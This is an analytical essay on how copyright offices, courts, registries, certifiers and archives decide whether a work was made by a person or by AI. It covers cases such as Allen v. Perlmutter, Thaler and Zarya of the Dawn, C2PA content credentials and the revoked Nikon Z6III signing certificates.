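A copyright office can give a divided answer about a work made partly by a person and partly by AI, because it decides which parts the person made, whereas a court deciding whether a recording is genuine looks for a yes or a no. In the United States, copyright covers only the parts a person made. The US Copyright Office separates the work into elements, such as a drawing, a text or an arrangement of pictures, and decides which of them the applicant can claim. It does not calculate a percentage.

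Copyright exists as soon as a person creates a work, even without registration, but the owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration before suing over a copy. A registration certificate also creates a presumption that the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are correct, so if the certificate covers too much, other people would have to prove it wrong.

### One picture's route through the Office

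Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, has gone through every stage of the procedure. The fullest account is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It is one side's brief, but it cites the correspondence throughout.

The process starts with the applicant, who must disclose any AI material that makes up more than a trivial amount of the work, exclude it from the claim and briefly describe what a person added. A few words such as "new artwork" are enough. Allen applied in September 2022, named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. The Office had long required applicants to exclude material they did not create, but it did not publish its guidance on AI until March 2023, so the omission counts against him less than it would today.

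An examiner then reviews the claim. The Office had learned from press coverage of the prize that Allen had used the image generator Midjourney, so the examiner asked for his prompts and later for the picture Midjourney had produced. Allen sent the picture but withheld the prompts, describing only the kinds of instruction they contained. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, chosen among the results, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the image with two AI tools. The examiner found that he had "added new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering that contribution alone. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application.

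The offer shows that the Office did not refuse the picture simply because AI had helped make it. But accepting would have given Allen little protection. The Midjourney image remains largely intact in the final picture, so a registration limited to his own changes would have left most of what people admired free to copy.

An applicant can ask the Office to reconsider twice, and Allen did. After the first request, the Office found that he was claiming material no human had authored and had not properly limited the application. After the second, the Office's Review Board found that his only contribution to the Midjourney image was the text prompt. The Board's decision was final within the Office.

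Allen then sued in a federal court in Colorado. The court reviews whether the refusal was arbitrary or contrary to law; it does not decide again who made the picture. It normally considers only the material the Office had, so Allen probably can't rely on the prompts he withheld from the examiner.

In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which was still awaiting a ruling in July 2026, Allen's best chance is to turn the case into a question of law. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Allen argues that the Copyright Office used the wrong legal standard, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The Office answers that it only applied a settled rule to Allen's facts, which is a kind of decision courts still defer to. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists William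 J. Martinez as the judge.

### What counts as a person's contribution

The Office's test is whether "a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements", as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) puts it. The report itself, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), works through the ways a person can contribute:

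| What the person did | What copyright covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI only to assist, for instance to outline a story or remove a crowd from a scene | The whole work, as before | A novelist who writes from an AI outline |
| Wrote prompts and chose a result | Nothing in the output | The Midjourney image in Allen's picture |
| Gave the AI system their own drawing, photograph or text | The parts still perceptible in the output | *Rose Enigma* |
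| Edited the output | The edits, if they are creative enough | The limited claim the Office offered Allen |
| Selected and arranged the material creatively | The selection and arrangement | *Zarya of the Dawn* |

The rule on prompts is the most disputed. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The Office compares a person writing prompts to a client commissioning an artist, and American courts have repeatedly held that describing the work you want, even in detail, does not make you its author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, by contrast, a man who had a printer combine a set of maps could be the author, because he gave specific directions and the printer only carried them out. The question is therefore whether an AI system transcribes the user's expression or generates the expression itself.

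To test this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the weather, lighting, framing and highly detailed wood. Gemini left out the wood and added details the prompt had not mentioned, including the cat's breed, colouring and expression, and a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

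In the Office's view, repeated prompting does not strengthen a claim to authorship, because the result of each attempt is still left to chance. US copyright law does not reward effort alone, so Allen's 624 attempts give him no better claim than one would. The Office also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by choosing to keep it. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared this to going to a gallery for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one; buying it would not make the buyer its author.

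Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user an author. Other commenters pointed to Jackson Pollock, who could not predict where every drop of paint would land, and to wildlife photographers who leave a camera running. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply them, and that the photographer chose the angle and exposure. In its view, authorship depends on control, and an artist can be the author of an unpredictable result.

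That reply weakens part of the Office's case. If unpredictability doesn't matter, getting two different cats from one prompt proves little. Midjourney users can also fix the "seed", the number that starts the process, and get nearly the same picture every time without controlling any more of it. The cat's breed and expression are stronger evidence, because somebody or something had to choose them and the user did not. A better image generator would have included the wood, but it would still have had to fill in whatever the prompt left out.

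The Office limited its conclusion to the technology generally available in January 2025 and said that giving users more control could change it. The hardest case will be a user who specifies nearly everything and leaves the system little to invent. The total ban on claims based on prompts would then be difficult to defend, and a court could reasonably ask which details the user had fixed, as it would with the instructions Andrien gave his printer.

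### Drawings, comics and cheese

The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing from it and gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg. The resulting image, *Rose Enigma*, kept the drawing's outline, features and leaves, but the system added depth, lighting and shadow. Kashtanova disclaimed the machine's additions, and the U.S. Copyright Office registered the "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible" in the image.

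The Office refused to register a picture called *SURYAST*, although it also began with a person's work. The applicant took a photograph and used an AI tool to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to it. The Review Board held that he had too little creative control over the output, and the report adds that his photograph was not clearly visible in it. The two works differ in degree, and careful examiners could disagree about a picture that falls between them. An applicant should therefore submit the original drawing or photograph with the output so that the examiner can compare them.

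This test easily settles the case of the newspaper's retouched photograph of a ship. The photographer's framing and choice of moment remain visible after Gemini adjusts the lighting, so the copyright in the original still covers them. The editor who typed the instruction gains no copyright. In the version with the missile, the original copyright still covers the surviving parts of the photograph, and nobody holds copyright in the missile.

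Kashtanova had earlier registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with human-written text and images from Midjourney. After learning how the images were made, the Office cancelled the registration and in February 2023 replaced it with a narrower one that covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. A rival could not legally reprint the comic, but could probably put one of its Midjourney images on a poster.

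The Office extended this reasoning to a single image, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, generated a picture and then replaced one region after another, a technique called inpainting. The Office first refused to register the picture, but did so in January 2025 after Keirsey supplied a time-lapse video of his work. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, but not the fragments themselves.

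The Office granted Keirsey a registration for an image made with dozens of regional edits, but denied Allen one for an image made with hundreds of prompts. It reasoned that a person who picks a region decides where each element goes, whereas a person who rewrites a prompt gets a whole new picture to accept or reject. Regional editing does give more control over the layout, but it adds much less control over what each region looks like, because the system still draws it. The narrow scope of Keirsey's registration is therefore right.

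A selection or arrangement must also meet a minimum standard to be registered. The Office generally will not register a combination of only two or three elements. It does not treat choosing one image from a set as creative, so a user who generates four pictures and keeps the best has nothing to register.

### What *Thaler* settled

Unlike Allen, who says he was the author, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler attributed the image *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* entirely to software called the Creativity Machine. The Copyright Office refused his application to register it, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court reasoned in part that the act measures the length of most copyrights by the author's life and lets a surviving spouse or child exercise some of the author's rights.

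The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* notes that the appeals court decided the case under the statute and did not address the broader constitutional issues. Congress might therefore be able to change the rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* reads this as leaving the Office's policy firmly in place. But the Court does not endorse a lower court's decision by declining to hear a case, so another appeals court could still disagree.

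*Thaler* was an easy case because Thaler claimed no creative role. It did not decide how much a person has to contribute, which is the issue in almost every practical dispute. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggests that *Allen* may provide guidance on that issue. But a ruling from one trial judge would not bind other courts, and it may depend mainly on how much the judge should defer to the Office.

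### When an applicant leaves the AI out

The Office examines about 500,000 applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it in the form and in any correspondence. It cannot interview them all as a university can interview a student, and a detector would be a poor substitute. With a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could wrongly flag up to 5,000 human works a year. The examiner needs to know whether the person arranged the material, edited it or supplied a drawing, and even a correct flag would not show that.

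The weakness of this system is that applicants may get a full certificate, rather than a narrower one, by hiding their use of AI. The Office investigated Allen's picture because it was famous. It is much less likely to investigate an obscure book cover.

Anyone who might need to enforce the copyright is still better off disclosing the use of AI. The Office says it has granted thousands of registrations for works made using AI, so disclosure doesn't necessarily prevent registration. If the Office discovers that an applicant concealed the use of AI, it can cancel or narrow the registration, as it did with *Zarya*. If the owner sues for infringement, the defendant can also use the omission to challenge the registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act.

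The defendant has to show that the applicant knew the information was wrong and that the Office would have refused registration had it known of the error. The court has to ask the Office whether it would have refused. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the law can excuse an error. An artist who sincerely believed that detailed prompts made her the author might therefore keep her registration, although the machine-made parts would still be unprotected. That excuse becomes less believable the longer the Office's guidance is in force.

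In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf*, a 2023 case in New Mexico, the court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that another person had created. The dispute was not about AI, but the same duty to exclude applies to AI-generated material. Knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500.

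A defendant can use the lawsuit to demand prompts, account records and working files, and so can investigate far more thoroughly than the examiner did. A bystander who suspects that a registered work is machine-made can't demand these records. She can write to the Copyright Office, but US copyright law, unlike trademark law, has no formal procedure for outsiders to oppose a registration. Most false claims will therefore go unchallenged unless somebody is sued.

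### China's demand for the working record

In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court also required a human author for copyright, but it set a different threshold for human authorship. Li had made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu had used it without permission. The court held that Li's selection of more than 150 prompts, together with his later adjustments, reflected his intellectual achievement and personal expression, so copyright protected the image and Li was its author.

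The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register Li's image, because it treats prompts as ideas and repeated attempts as effort, and copyright protects neither. The Chinese court saw a person making aesthetic choices and refining them until the picture matched his intentions. Both views are coherent, and they differ mostly on whether choosing and refining an image can count as creating it.

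*Li v. Liu* does not bind other Chinese courts, and some later claimants have lost. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused protection to AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair after the claimant could not reproduce them or supply records of how she had made them. The Beijing Internet Court itself later rejected a claim to an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant. The claimant simulated the creative process afterwards but had kept no record of the original.

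These rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. If prompts can make someone an author, a court has to see them, because an image alone cannot show whether its maker wrote 150 careful instructions or a single careless one. The Beijing court was also right to discount the simulation. Like a drawing demonstration after an accusation, it shows a person's present ability but is weak evidence of how she made the original.

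In China, the most valuable evidence is therefore the log of prompts, settings and rejected versions, while in the United States it is whatever shows the person's own expression, such as a sketch they put into the system or layers they edited afterwards. Allen's refusal to share his prompts may have made little difference to the US Copyright Office, but it could have lost him the case in a Chinese court.

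Other countries fall between these positions. Japan's May 2024 guidelines list the number of attempts among the relevant factors, along with the instructions, the selection and any later corrections. British law has a rule, older than generative AI, for works that a computer generates without a human author, which gives a 50-year right to whoever made the necessary arrangements. When the US report appeared, no British court had applied that rule to generative AI, and the government was consulting on it. The same picture can therefore have a copyright owner in one country but not in another, so a ruling on authorship should name the law it applies.

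### Declaring AI's role facet by facet

Outside copyright, people mostly want to know whom to credit and how far to trust the work. A statement that "AI was used" answers neither question. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, suggests describing AI's role in a text with six separate ratings, called facets:

| Facet | Question | Lowest level | Highest level |
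|---|---|---|---|
| Form | How much did the existing text change? | F0, no change | F4, restructured throughout |
| Generation | How did the text come into being? | G0, a person wrote it | G5, a structured process of many steps |
| Evaluation | Who checked it? | E0, nobody | E4, several stages or independent reviewers |
| Intent | What was the AI for? | I0, no stated purpose | I4, ideas and argument |
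| Control | Who directed the work? | C0, a person entirely | C4, a largely automatic process |
| Traceability | Can anyone reconstruct the process? | T0, no record | T4, independently verifiable records |

The first three form a basic version for everyday use. An author can rate a whole document, a section or a single paragraph. A student who let Grammarly correct her essay's grammar could declare F2 and G0, while one who had it write a paragraph from a short instruction would have to declare G2 for that paragraph. The accusation against Orion Newby at Adelphi blurred this distinction, and if the university had used such a form, he and his professor would at least have been arguing about the same thing.

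The facets also separate qualities that people tend to confuse. For example, a chatbot's paragraph may have been checked more carefully than a person's.

However, the levels are hard to apply. The basic version alone allows 150 combinations, and all six facets allow 18,750. Xexéo warns of fatigue and false precision, and calls for tests of whether different people would rate the same text alike. Nobody has run those tests, but Xexéo rates the paper's own traceability as T2 (prompts or excerpts are available) in one place and T3 (full logs and intermediate versions are available) in another. Busy authors are unlikely to be more consistent than the scale's inventor.

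A wrong rating could then look like a lie. A journal that adopts the scale should handle disagreements over neighbouring levels with corrections, and reserve misconduct charges for large gaps between the declared and actual levels, such as declaring G0 for a chapter that a chatbot wrote. Every rating below T4 also depends on the author's word or on records the author supplies, much as a copyright application does.

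### Who signs a proof

Mathematicians care more about credit than about copyright, which does not protect a theorem. AI systems now produce valid proofs, and people disagree about whose names should go on them.

OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts that another post on the blog had named the researchers who prompted the system and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people at the end of the process. His objection is reasonable, since the engineers who built the model may have contributed more than whoever typed the question. But when a paper lists only a company, readers can't tell who checked the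 proof or whom to ask if they find a gap.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. It also asks authors to disclose their tools in a separate section of each paper and to look for the earlier human work behind an AI result. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, which has more than 4,400 signatories.

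The case for human responsibility is strong. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics in refusing to list AI tools as authors, because a tool cannot be held responsible for its errors. Credit is harder to assign. If a model found the central idea and a person only verified it, a paper signed by that person alone misleads readers about who solved the problem, unless they read the disclosure.

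Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Michael Harris, who helped draft the declaration, responds to them in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner. He openly describes the declaration's position on authorship as a political statement rather than a deduction from a universal concept of the author. That description is fair, because the declaration is partly an attempt to protect a profession in which young researchers need credit to get jobs, and facts about how a proof was produced can't settle whether that aim is worth pursuing.

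The dispute would be easier to manage if the list of authors didn't have to show both who deserves credit and who is responsible for mistakes. With AI, those may no longer be the same. A journal could require at least one named person to vouch for the proof, and state next to the names who or what found the main idea. It could then leave the AI system off the list of authors without misleading readers.

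### Whether one label can be right

A single label, "human" or "AI", can accurately describe works at the extremes. Thaler's image was AI-made by his own account, and a novel is still human work if its author used AI only to check the spelling. In between, the right label depends on what someone wants to know. Midjourney produced the composition of Allen's picture, and Allen did some of the finishing. *Zarya of the Dawn* has a human script and machine-made drawings, so labeling the whole comic "AI" would deny Kashtanova credit for the writing, while "human" would extend that credit to the drawings.

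Expressing shares of authorship as percentages would be no better. Nobody can say whether a comic's script is 30% or 70% of the work, and a figure based on word counts or working hours would not measure who made the creative choices. For example, Allen's hundreds of attempts would make him look like the main author of an image whose details he mostly did not choose.

Some bodies need a yes-or-no answer. A competition has to admit or reject an entry, and a platform may have room for only one icon. They can still decide fairly if their rule names the element that matters. An entrant can follow the rule "a person must have drawn the figures", and a judge can apply it. Under "no AI art", both would have to guess whether *Rose Enigma* is allowed.

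When a label has room for a sentence, the copyright form is a better model than a binary label or six ratings. Applicants state on the form what the person made and what the claim excludes. For *Zarya*, the label would be "text and page layout by Kris Kashtanova; images generated with Midjourney". Readers can understand this without a legend, and a challenger can dispute either part separately.

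## Provenance registries and human-authorship certificates

A label like the one for *Zarya of the Dawn* helps only while it stays with the work. If someone copies one picture out of the comic and posts it, viewers can't tell that Midjourney made it unless that information is also recorded elsewhere. A provenance registry is a database that keeps such records separate from the files, so people can look up a file that has lost its own record.

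A registry entry shows that somebody recorded a claim by a certain date, but not that the claim was true. Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025) note in *Content ARCs* that Story Protocol, a blockchain service where creators register and license their work, accepts details such as the author and the time of creation without first verifying that the work is authentic. Someone could therefore register an illustrator's drawing as their own, and the registry would preserve the false claim.

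The date alone can still decide some disputes. If a trustworthy registry has held a recording since 2019, a music generator released in 2024 cannot have made it. If an illustrator registered a drawing on 3 May, a rival who says she first drew it in June did not draw it first. But the entry does not disprove a rival's claim that she drew it in April and never registered it. C2PA, the coalition that runs the Content Credentials format, fairly accurately describes its own time-stamps as providing "proof of existence".

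### Looking up a file that has lost its record

Suppose the agency signed its photograph of the ship, embedded a watermark in it, and stored a copy of the signed record and a fingerprint in a registry. Months later the picture turns up on a social network without any metadata. An examiner would take these steps:

1. *Find something to search with.* The watermark may carry a reference number for the record. If the tool finds no watermark, the examiner computes a fingerprint.
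2. *Query the registry.* The search may find a record, find none, or fail because the registry does not respond. Young and colleagues count the last two as different results, and the examiner should too, because an outage is not evidence about the picture.
3. *Recover the record* and check who signed it.
4. *Compare the file with the code in the record*, which matches only the exact file the agency signed.
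5. *Compare the two pictures by eye*, using a stored thumbnail or the agency's original.

The last step matters because a copy that a platform has recompressed will fail the fourth step. The version with the missile has the same sea and framing as the original and much of the same ship, so its fingerprint might lead to the agency's record, which would be genuine but describe a different picture. A tool that displayed the agency's name under the sinking ship would make the fake more convincing.

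### When the search finds the wrong picture

A fingerprint search can also return a picture unrelated to the file. The International Standard Content Code uses pHash, an old fingerprinting method that reduces a picture to 64 bits. Balan and colleagues calculate that a registry of 5 billion items has about a 50% chance of containing at least one pair with the same code by accident.

That figure covers the whole registry, but an examiner usually looks up one file. If codes are spread at random, the chance that one file has exactly the same code as any of 5 billion unrelated items is about one in 3.7 billion.

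The bigger problem is that a useful registry has to accept near matches, or it would miss copies with small edits. If it accepts codes that differ in up to 8 of the 64 bits, about 5.1 billion codes count as a match for any given file. If codes were random, a search of 5 billion items would then return an average of 1.4 unrelated ones. The true number could be higher because real pictures are less varied than random codes. Many photographs show a ship on a flat horizon, for example.

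Longer codes would remove nearly all of these accidental matches, but pictures that look alike would still be confused with each other. Balan and colleagues point out that PhotoDNA (144 bits) and PDQ (256 bits) still produce false matches after small manipulations. Newer methods use a trained neural network and work better, but a trained model is hard to turn into an open standard, and the technology changes faster than standards bodies work. Registries that adopt different models can't search each other's codes.

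### Two entries for one picture

Sometimes a search correctly finds two entries for the same picture. Suppose a stranger downloaded a preview of the ship photograph and registered it a day before the agency did. The earlier date shows only that the stranger registered it first. The examiner should ask each side for something a person with only a downloaded copy would not have, such as the camera's raw file or the frames taken just before and after. A wider, uncropped version used to be good evidence too, but AI tools can now generate plausible surroundings for a cropped picture.

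No body has general authority to settle such conflicts. A registry's operator can apply its own terms, and a court can decide who owns the picture. Putting the registry on a blockchain makes entries harder to alter secretly, but does not help to choose between two of them. Balan and colleagues add that most decentralised systems identify people by wallet address, which shows that somebody controls a key but not who that person is. Until someone with authority decides, the registry should display both entries and mark them as disputed.

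Balan and colleagues consider a single global registry impractical and propose a federation of registries searchable from one place. They designed it so that AI developers could check the rights to training material and pay for it. It would also suit an adjudicator, because one search would return both entries for the ship, whereas a search of the wrong registry might return only the stranger's. They leave open who would operate the registries and who would be liable for mistakes. Both questions would need answers before a court or university could rely on the results.

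### Who decides which signatures count

An examiner who recovers a signed record still needs a reason to trust the signer. C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities, the organisations that issue signing certificates. Until recently, this list was unofficial and maintained internally (C2PA, 2025). It is now part of a conformance programme that C2PA opened in 2025.

The programme admits products, such as a camera model or an image generator. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the company behind the product signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits documents about the product's security, including how it creates and stores its signing keys. If C2PA accepts the product, the company applies to a certificate authority. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL, explains that SSL asks for C2PA's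 letter of conformance and the product's public key, and verifies that the company legally exists and is operating. The certificate states one of two assurance levels, depending on how well the product protects the signing process.

C2PA's *FAQs* call these requirements "stringent". But Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk about the programme, reports that applicants in the first phase only had to assert that they met them, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. For products admitted that way, a place on the list means the company formally promised that it met the requirements and answered questions about that promise. This is useful, but much weaker than independent testing.

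Because C2PA admits products rather than people, a valid signature from a camera does not identify the photographer. The core standard leaves out attribution to people and organisations to protect privacy. IPTC runs a separate list for news publishers, and a publisher may use a listed certificate only for its own content. A software company that signs for several newsrooms with one certificate cannot join, because listing it would make all its customers "verified" publishers.

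Two tools can also give different results for the same signature, even when both work correctly, because they use different trust lists. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that C2PA froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026 but the public Verify tool continued to use it. A product that appears only on the new list could therefore pass in one tool and show as unknown in another. An examiner should record which list the tool used.

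### How Nikon withdrew its certificates

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in firmware released on 27 August 2025. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described a flaw in the function, which was still in beta. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode accepted a raw file from a second camera that had no certificate and signed the result as its own photograph.

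Horshack then used Gemini to make a picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's raw format, and got the camera to sign that too. C2PA's *FAQs* state that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards. This is wrong, because Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken without breaking the cryptography. A review of documents about key storage would probably not have caught the flaw.

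Nikon suspended the service and emailed its users later in September. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the message, in which Nikon said it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on pictures already signed "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost this evidence.

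This was harsh but correct. When a thief steals a signing key on a known date, a trusted time-stamp can keep earlier signatures valid by proving that they predate the theft. Nikon's flaw had existed since the launch, so there was no date before which all signatures could be trusted, and nobody could tell from a signature whether the owner had used the camera properly.

The fake still passed some checks after revocation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so the pug image passed until Horshack forced the tool to check for them. Cameras that had not connected to Nikon's cloud since the suspension could also keep signing new pictures. heise online's *Photo news* also found that some checking sites still accepted the forged images.

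Part of the cause is a design trade-off. Checking for revocation usually means contacting a server, which is slow and tells the server's operator what someone is checking. C2PA's time-stamps let a tool skip that step by showing that the certificate was valid when the content was signed. This helps when an ordinary certificate has expired, but it could also let a forgery pass if it was made before anyone discovered the flaw.

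A year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October, does not list a repair.

An adjudicator who receives a Z6III picture from those weeks should treat it like any unsigned photograph. The revoked certificate is not evidence that the picture is fake, and the photographer can still rely on the raw file and witnesses. For any other signed file, the examiner should turn on the revocation check and record the date of the check, because the certificate may be revoked later.

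### Logs that link an output to an account

Companies that run AI systems may hold better evidence than any public registry. If a company keeps its users' prompts and outputs, it can search them for a disputed text or image and find the account that produced it. A long, exact match dated before the work appeared would nearly settle whether the system made it.

A match in an AI company's logs would not settle who made the content, since people share accounts. Finding no match is also weak evidence, because the company may have deleted the log or the user may have used a competitor's model. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* that logs are no help when someone runs an open model on their own computer, and that investigators may need cooperation from companies in other countries.

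Access to a company's logs depends on legal power. Police can seek a warrant or another court order, and a party to a lawsuit can ask the court to order disclosure. In China, according to Young and colleagues, companies that offer generation services must store log information. A university or publisher has no power to search a company's logs, so it can only ask the accused to export their own history. An export containing the disputed essay is strong evidence against a student, but one without it proves little, because the student may have a second account.

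The loss of privacy mostly affects people who are not part of any dispute. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

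Guan and colleagues propose that the image generator embed a signed identifier for the user in every picture, which would avoid the need for a central log. Software on the platform would check each picture together with its caption, and investigators would decode the identifier only if the software flagged the post as harmful. This could catch threats that a check of the picture alone would miss, such as their example of a harmless street scene posted with the words "I know your address".

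A mark that leads to a person makes a classifier's mistakes much more harmful. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 10 million harmless posts, it could lead to identifying the people behind 100,000 of them. Governments could also abuse such a mark to find their critics. The classifier should at most alert a reviewer, and revealing a name should require a court order.

Most disputes over authorship can be settled without naming the user. A teacher or an editor wants to know whether a company's system produced a text, and the company could answer yes or no. It should do so only for long passages and for people with a reason to ask, since otherwise anyone could find out what strangers had been writing with a chatbot.

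### Certificates that a person wrote the work

An author can also try to settle the question before a dispute arises. The Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" certification in January 2025. The author attests that a person wrote the book's text and signs a licence agreement, and may then put the Guild's mark on the cover. Minor help, such as spelling and grammar checks, does not disqualify a book. A public database lists the certified titles, so readers can check that a mark is real. The attestation applies only to the text, so a certified book may have a cover made by AI.

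The scheme relies on the author's word rather than an examination of the manuscript. A certificate is a dated claim in a registry, like those described above, with a penalty for lying. An author who lies has no right to use the mark and can be penalized under contract and trademark law. This should be a stronger deterrent for a professional with a reputation to protect than for someone who publishes fifty books a month under invented names.

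Suppose 20% of the books in some category are AI-written but passed off as human work, and that 15% of those books and 30% of the human-written ones receive a certificate. A certificate then lowers the probability that AI wrote a book from 20% to 11%. If the certifier inspected drafts and only 1.5% of the AI-written books were certified, the probability would fall to about 1%. In the first case, a book without a certificate would have a 23% chance of being AI-written, so a missing certificate should hardly count against anyone.

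Challenging a certificate is difficult. A reader can complain to the certifier but can't demand the author's drafts, and a detector's score would have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. US trademark law can help indirectly, because someone harmed by a registered certification mark can ask for its cancellation if the owner fails to control how people use it, or discriminates by refusing it to someone who meets the standard. Cancellation could remove a badly run scheme, but it would be far too drastic a remedy for one wrongly certified book.

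A certifier should therefore publish how many certificates people have challenged and how many it has withdrawn. A database of certified titles provides neither number. A record of no withdrawals could mean either that every author was honest or that nobody checked. The certifier could ask one in fifty authors, chosen at random, for their drafts, and announce this rule beforehand. This would make the number of withdrawals meaningful and cost far less than inspecting every book. A selected author should have the same chance to explain missing drafts as an accused student.

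### Whether one registry should hold everything

A central registry would be simpler for the people who decide disputes, because one search would find every rival entry and one revocation notice would reach every tool. The Nikon case is a good reason to take the second advantage seriously.

Cost is the most ordinary objection. Young and colleagues warn that fingerprinting becomes expensive at scale because people have to review the matches, and they need stored thumbnails as well as codes to do it. A video may need a code for every frame and another for its sound. Certificates also cost money, and C2PA lets each certificate authority set its own fees. A large news agency can absorb these costs far more easily than a freelance photographer can.

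Exclusion is more serious, because very little genuine material is in the system. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that its monitoring tool, Metawatch, found Content Credentials on only 15 (0.22%) of the 6,845 images it had checked by mid-2026. If viewers began to expect a registered record, they would doubt nearly everything else, including a bystander's phone video of police abuse. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that missing credentials can already count against content.

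The same organisation objects to the risk of surveillance. It notes that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, accepts that people could lose control of their personal information and that governments or companies could use the system to suppress speech. C2PA asks companies to let creators choose whether to take part, but a product could override that choice. A central registry would add another risk, because its operator could see who had looked up which picture and when.

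Control by a few firms is a problem even without a central database. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all had seats on C2PA's steering committee, and also sell or run products that need C2PA's approval. C2PA calls its conformance programme "transparent and unbiased". The public lists of products and authorities support the claim of transparency, but the claim of impartiality would be easier to believe if rejected applicants could appeal to someone outside the coalition.

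If there were only one registry, attackers could also block every check by disabling it. Young and colleagues describe attackers overloading a checking service just before they release a fake, so that nobody can check it while it spreads. With several registries, an attacker would have to disable all of them, or at least the ones that hold the relevant record.

The objections are strongest against storing all the records in one place, and much weaker against sharing a list of revoked certificates and a search method. The federated design of Balan and colleagues comes close to keeping the records separate while sharing the other two, provided the common search point doesn't log who searched for what. Registration should also remain voluntary, and decision-makers should count an entry in favor of the person who has one without counting the lack of one against anyone else.

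## Archives and independent verification groups

An archive keeps the items themselves, often after the people who made them have died. To decide whether an item is authentic, archivists usually ask where it came from, who has held it since, and whether anyone could have changed it, and they pay little attention to how real it looks.

### What makes a record authentic

The standard test for a record's authenticity comes from InterPARES, an international research project on electronic records. *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) defines an authentic record as one that is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption. An archivist shows this by establishing the record's identity and integrity.

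Identity covers who made the record, when, for what purpose, and which other records it belongs with. Integrity means that the record is complete and its essentials are unaltered, even if the file is no longer identical bit for bit. An email is still authentic if only its text, date and correspondents survive, but a map must also keep its colours. This standard is less strict than a check of Content Credentials, which fails if someone converts the file.

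Archivists traditionally presumed a record authentic if its creator had relied on it in ordinary business and it had remained in unbroken custody. A tax office that used a ledger every day had good reason to keep it accurate and little reason to deceive future historians. But Duranti (2002), who directed InterPARES, argued that reliance and unbroken custody are no longer enough for electronic records, because people can easily alter them in storage, in transit or when moving them to a new system.

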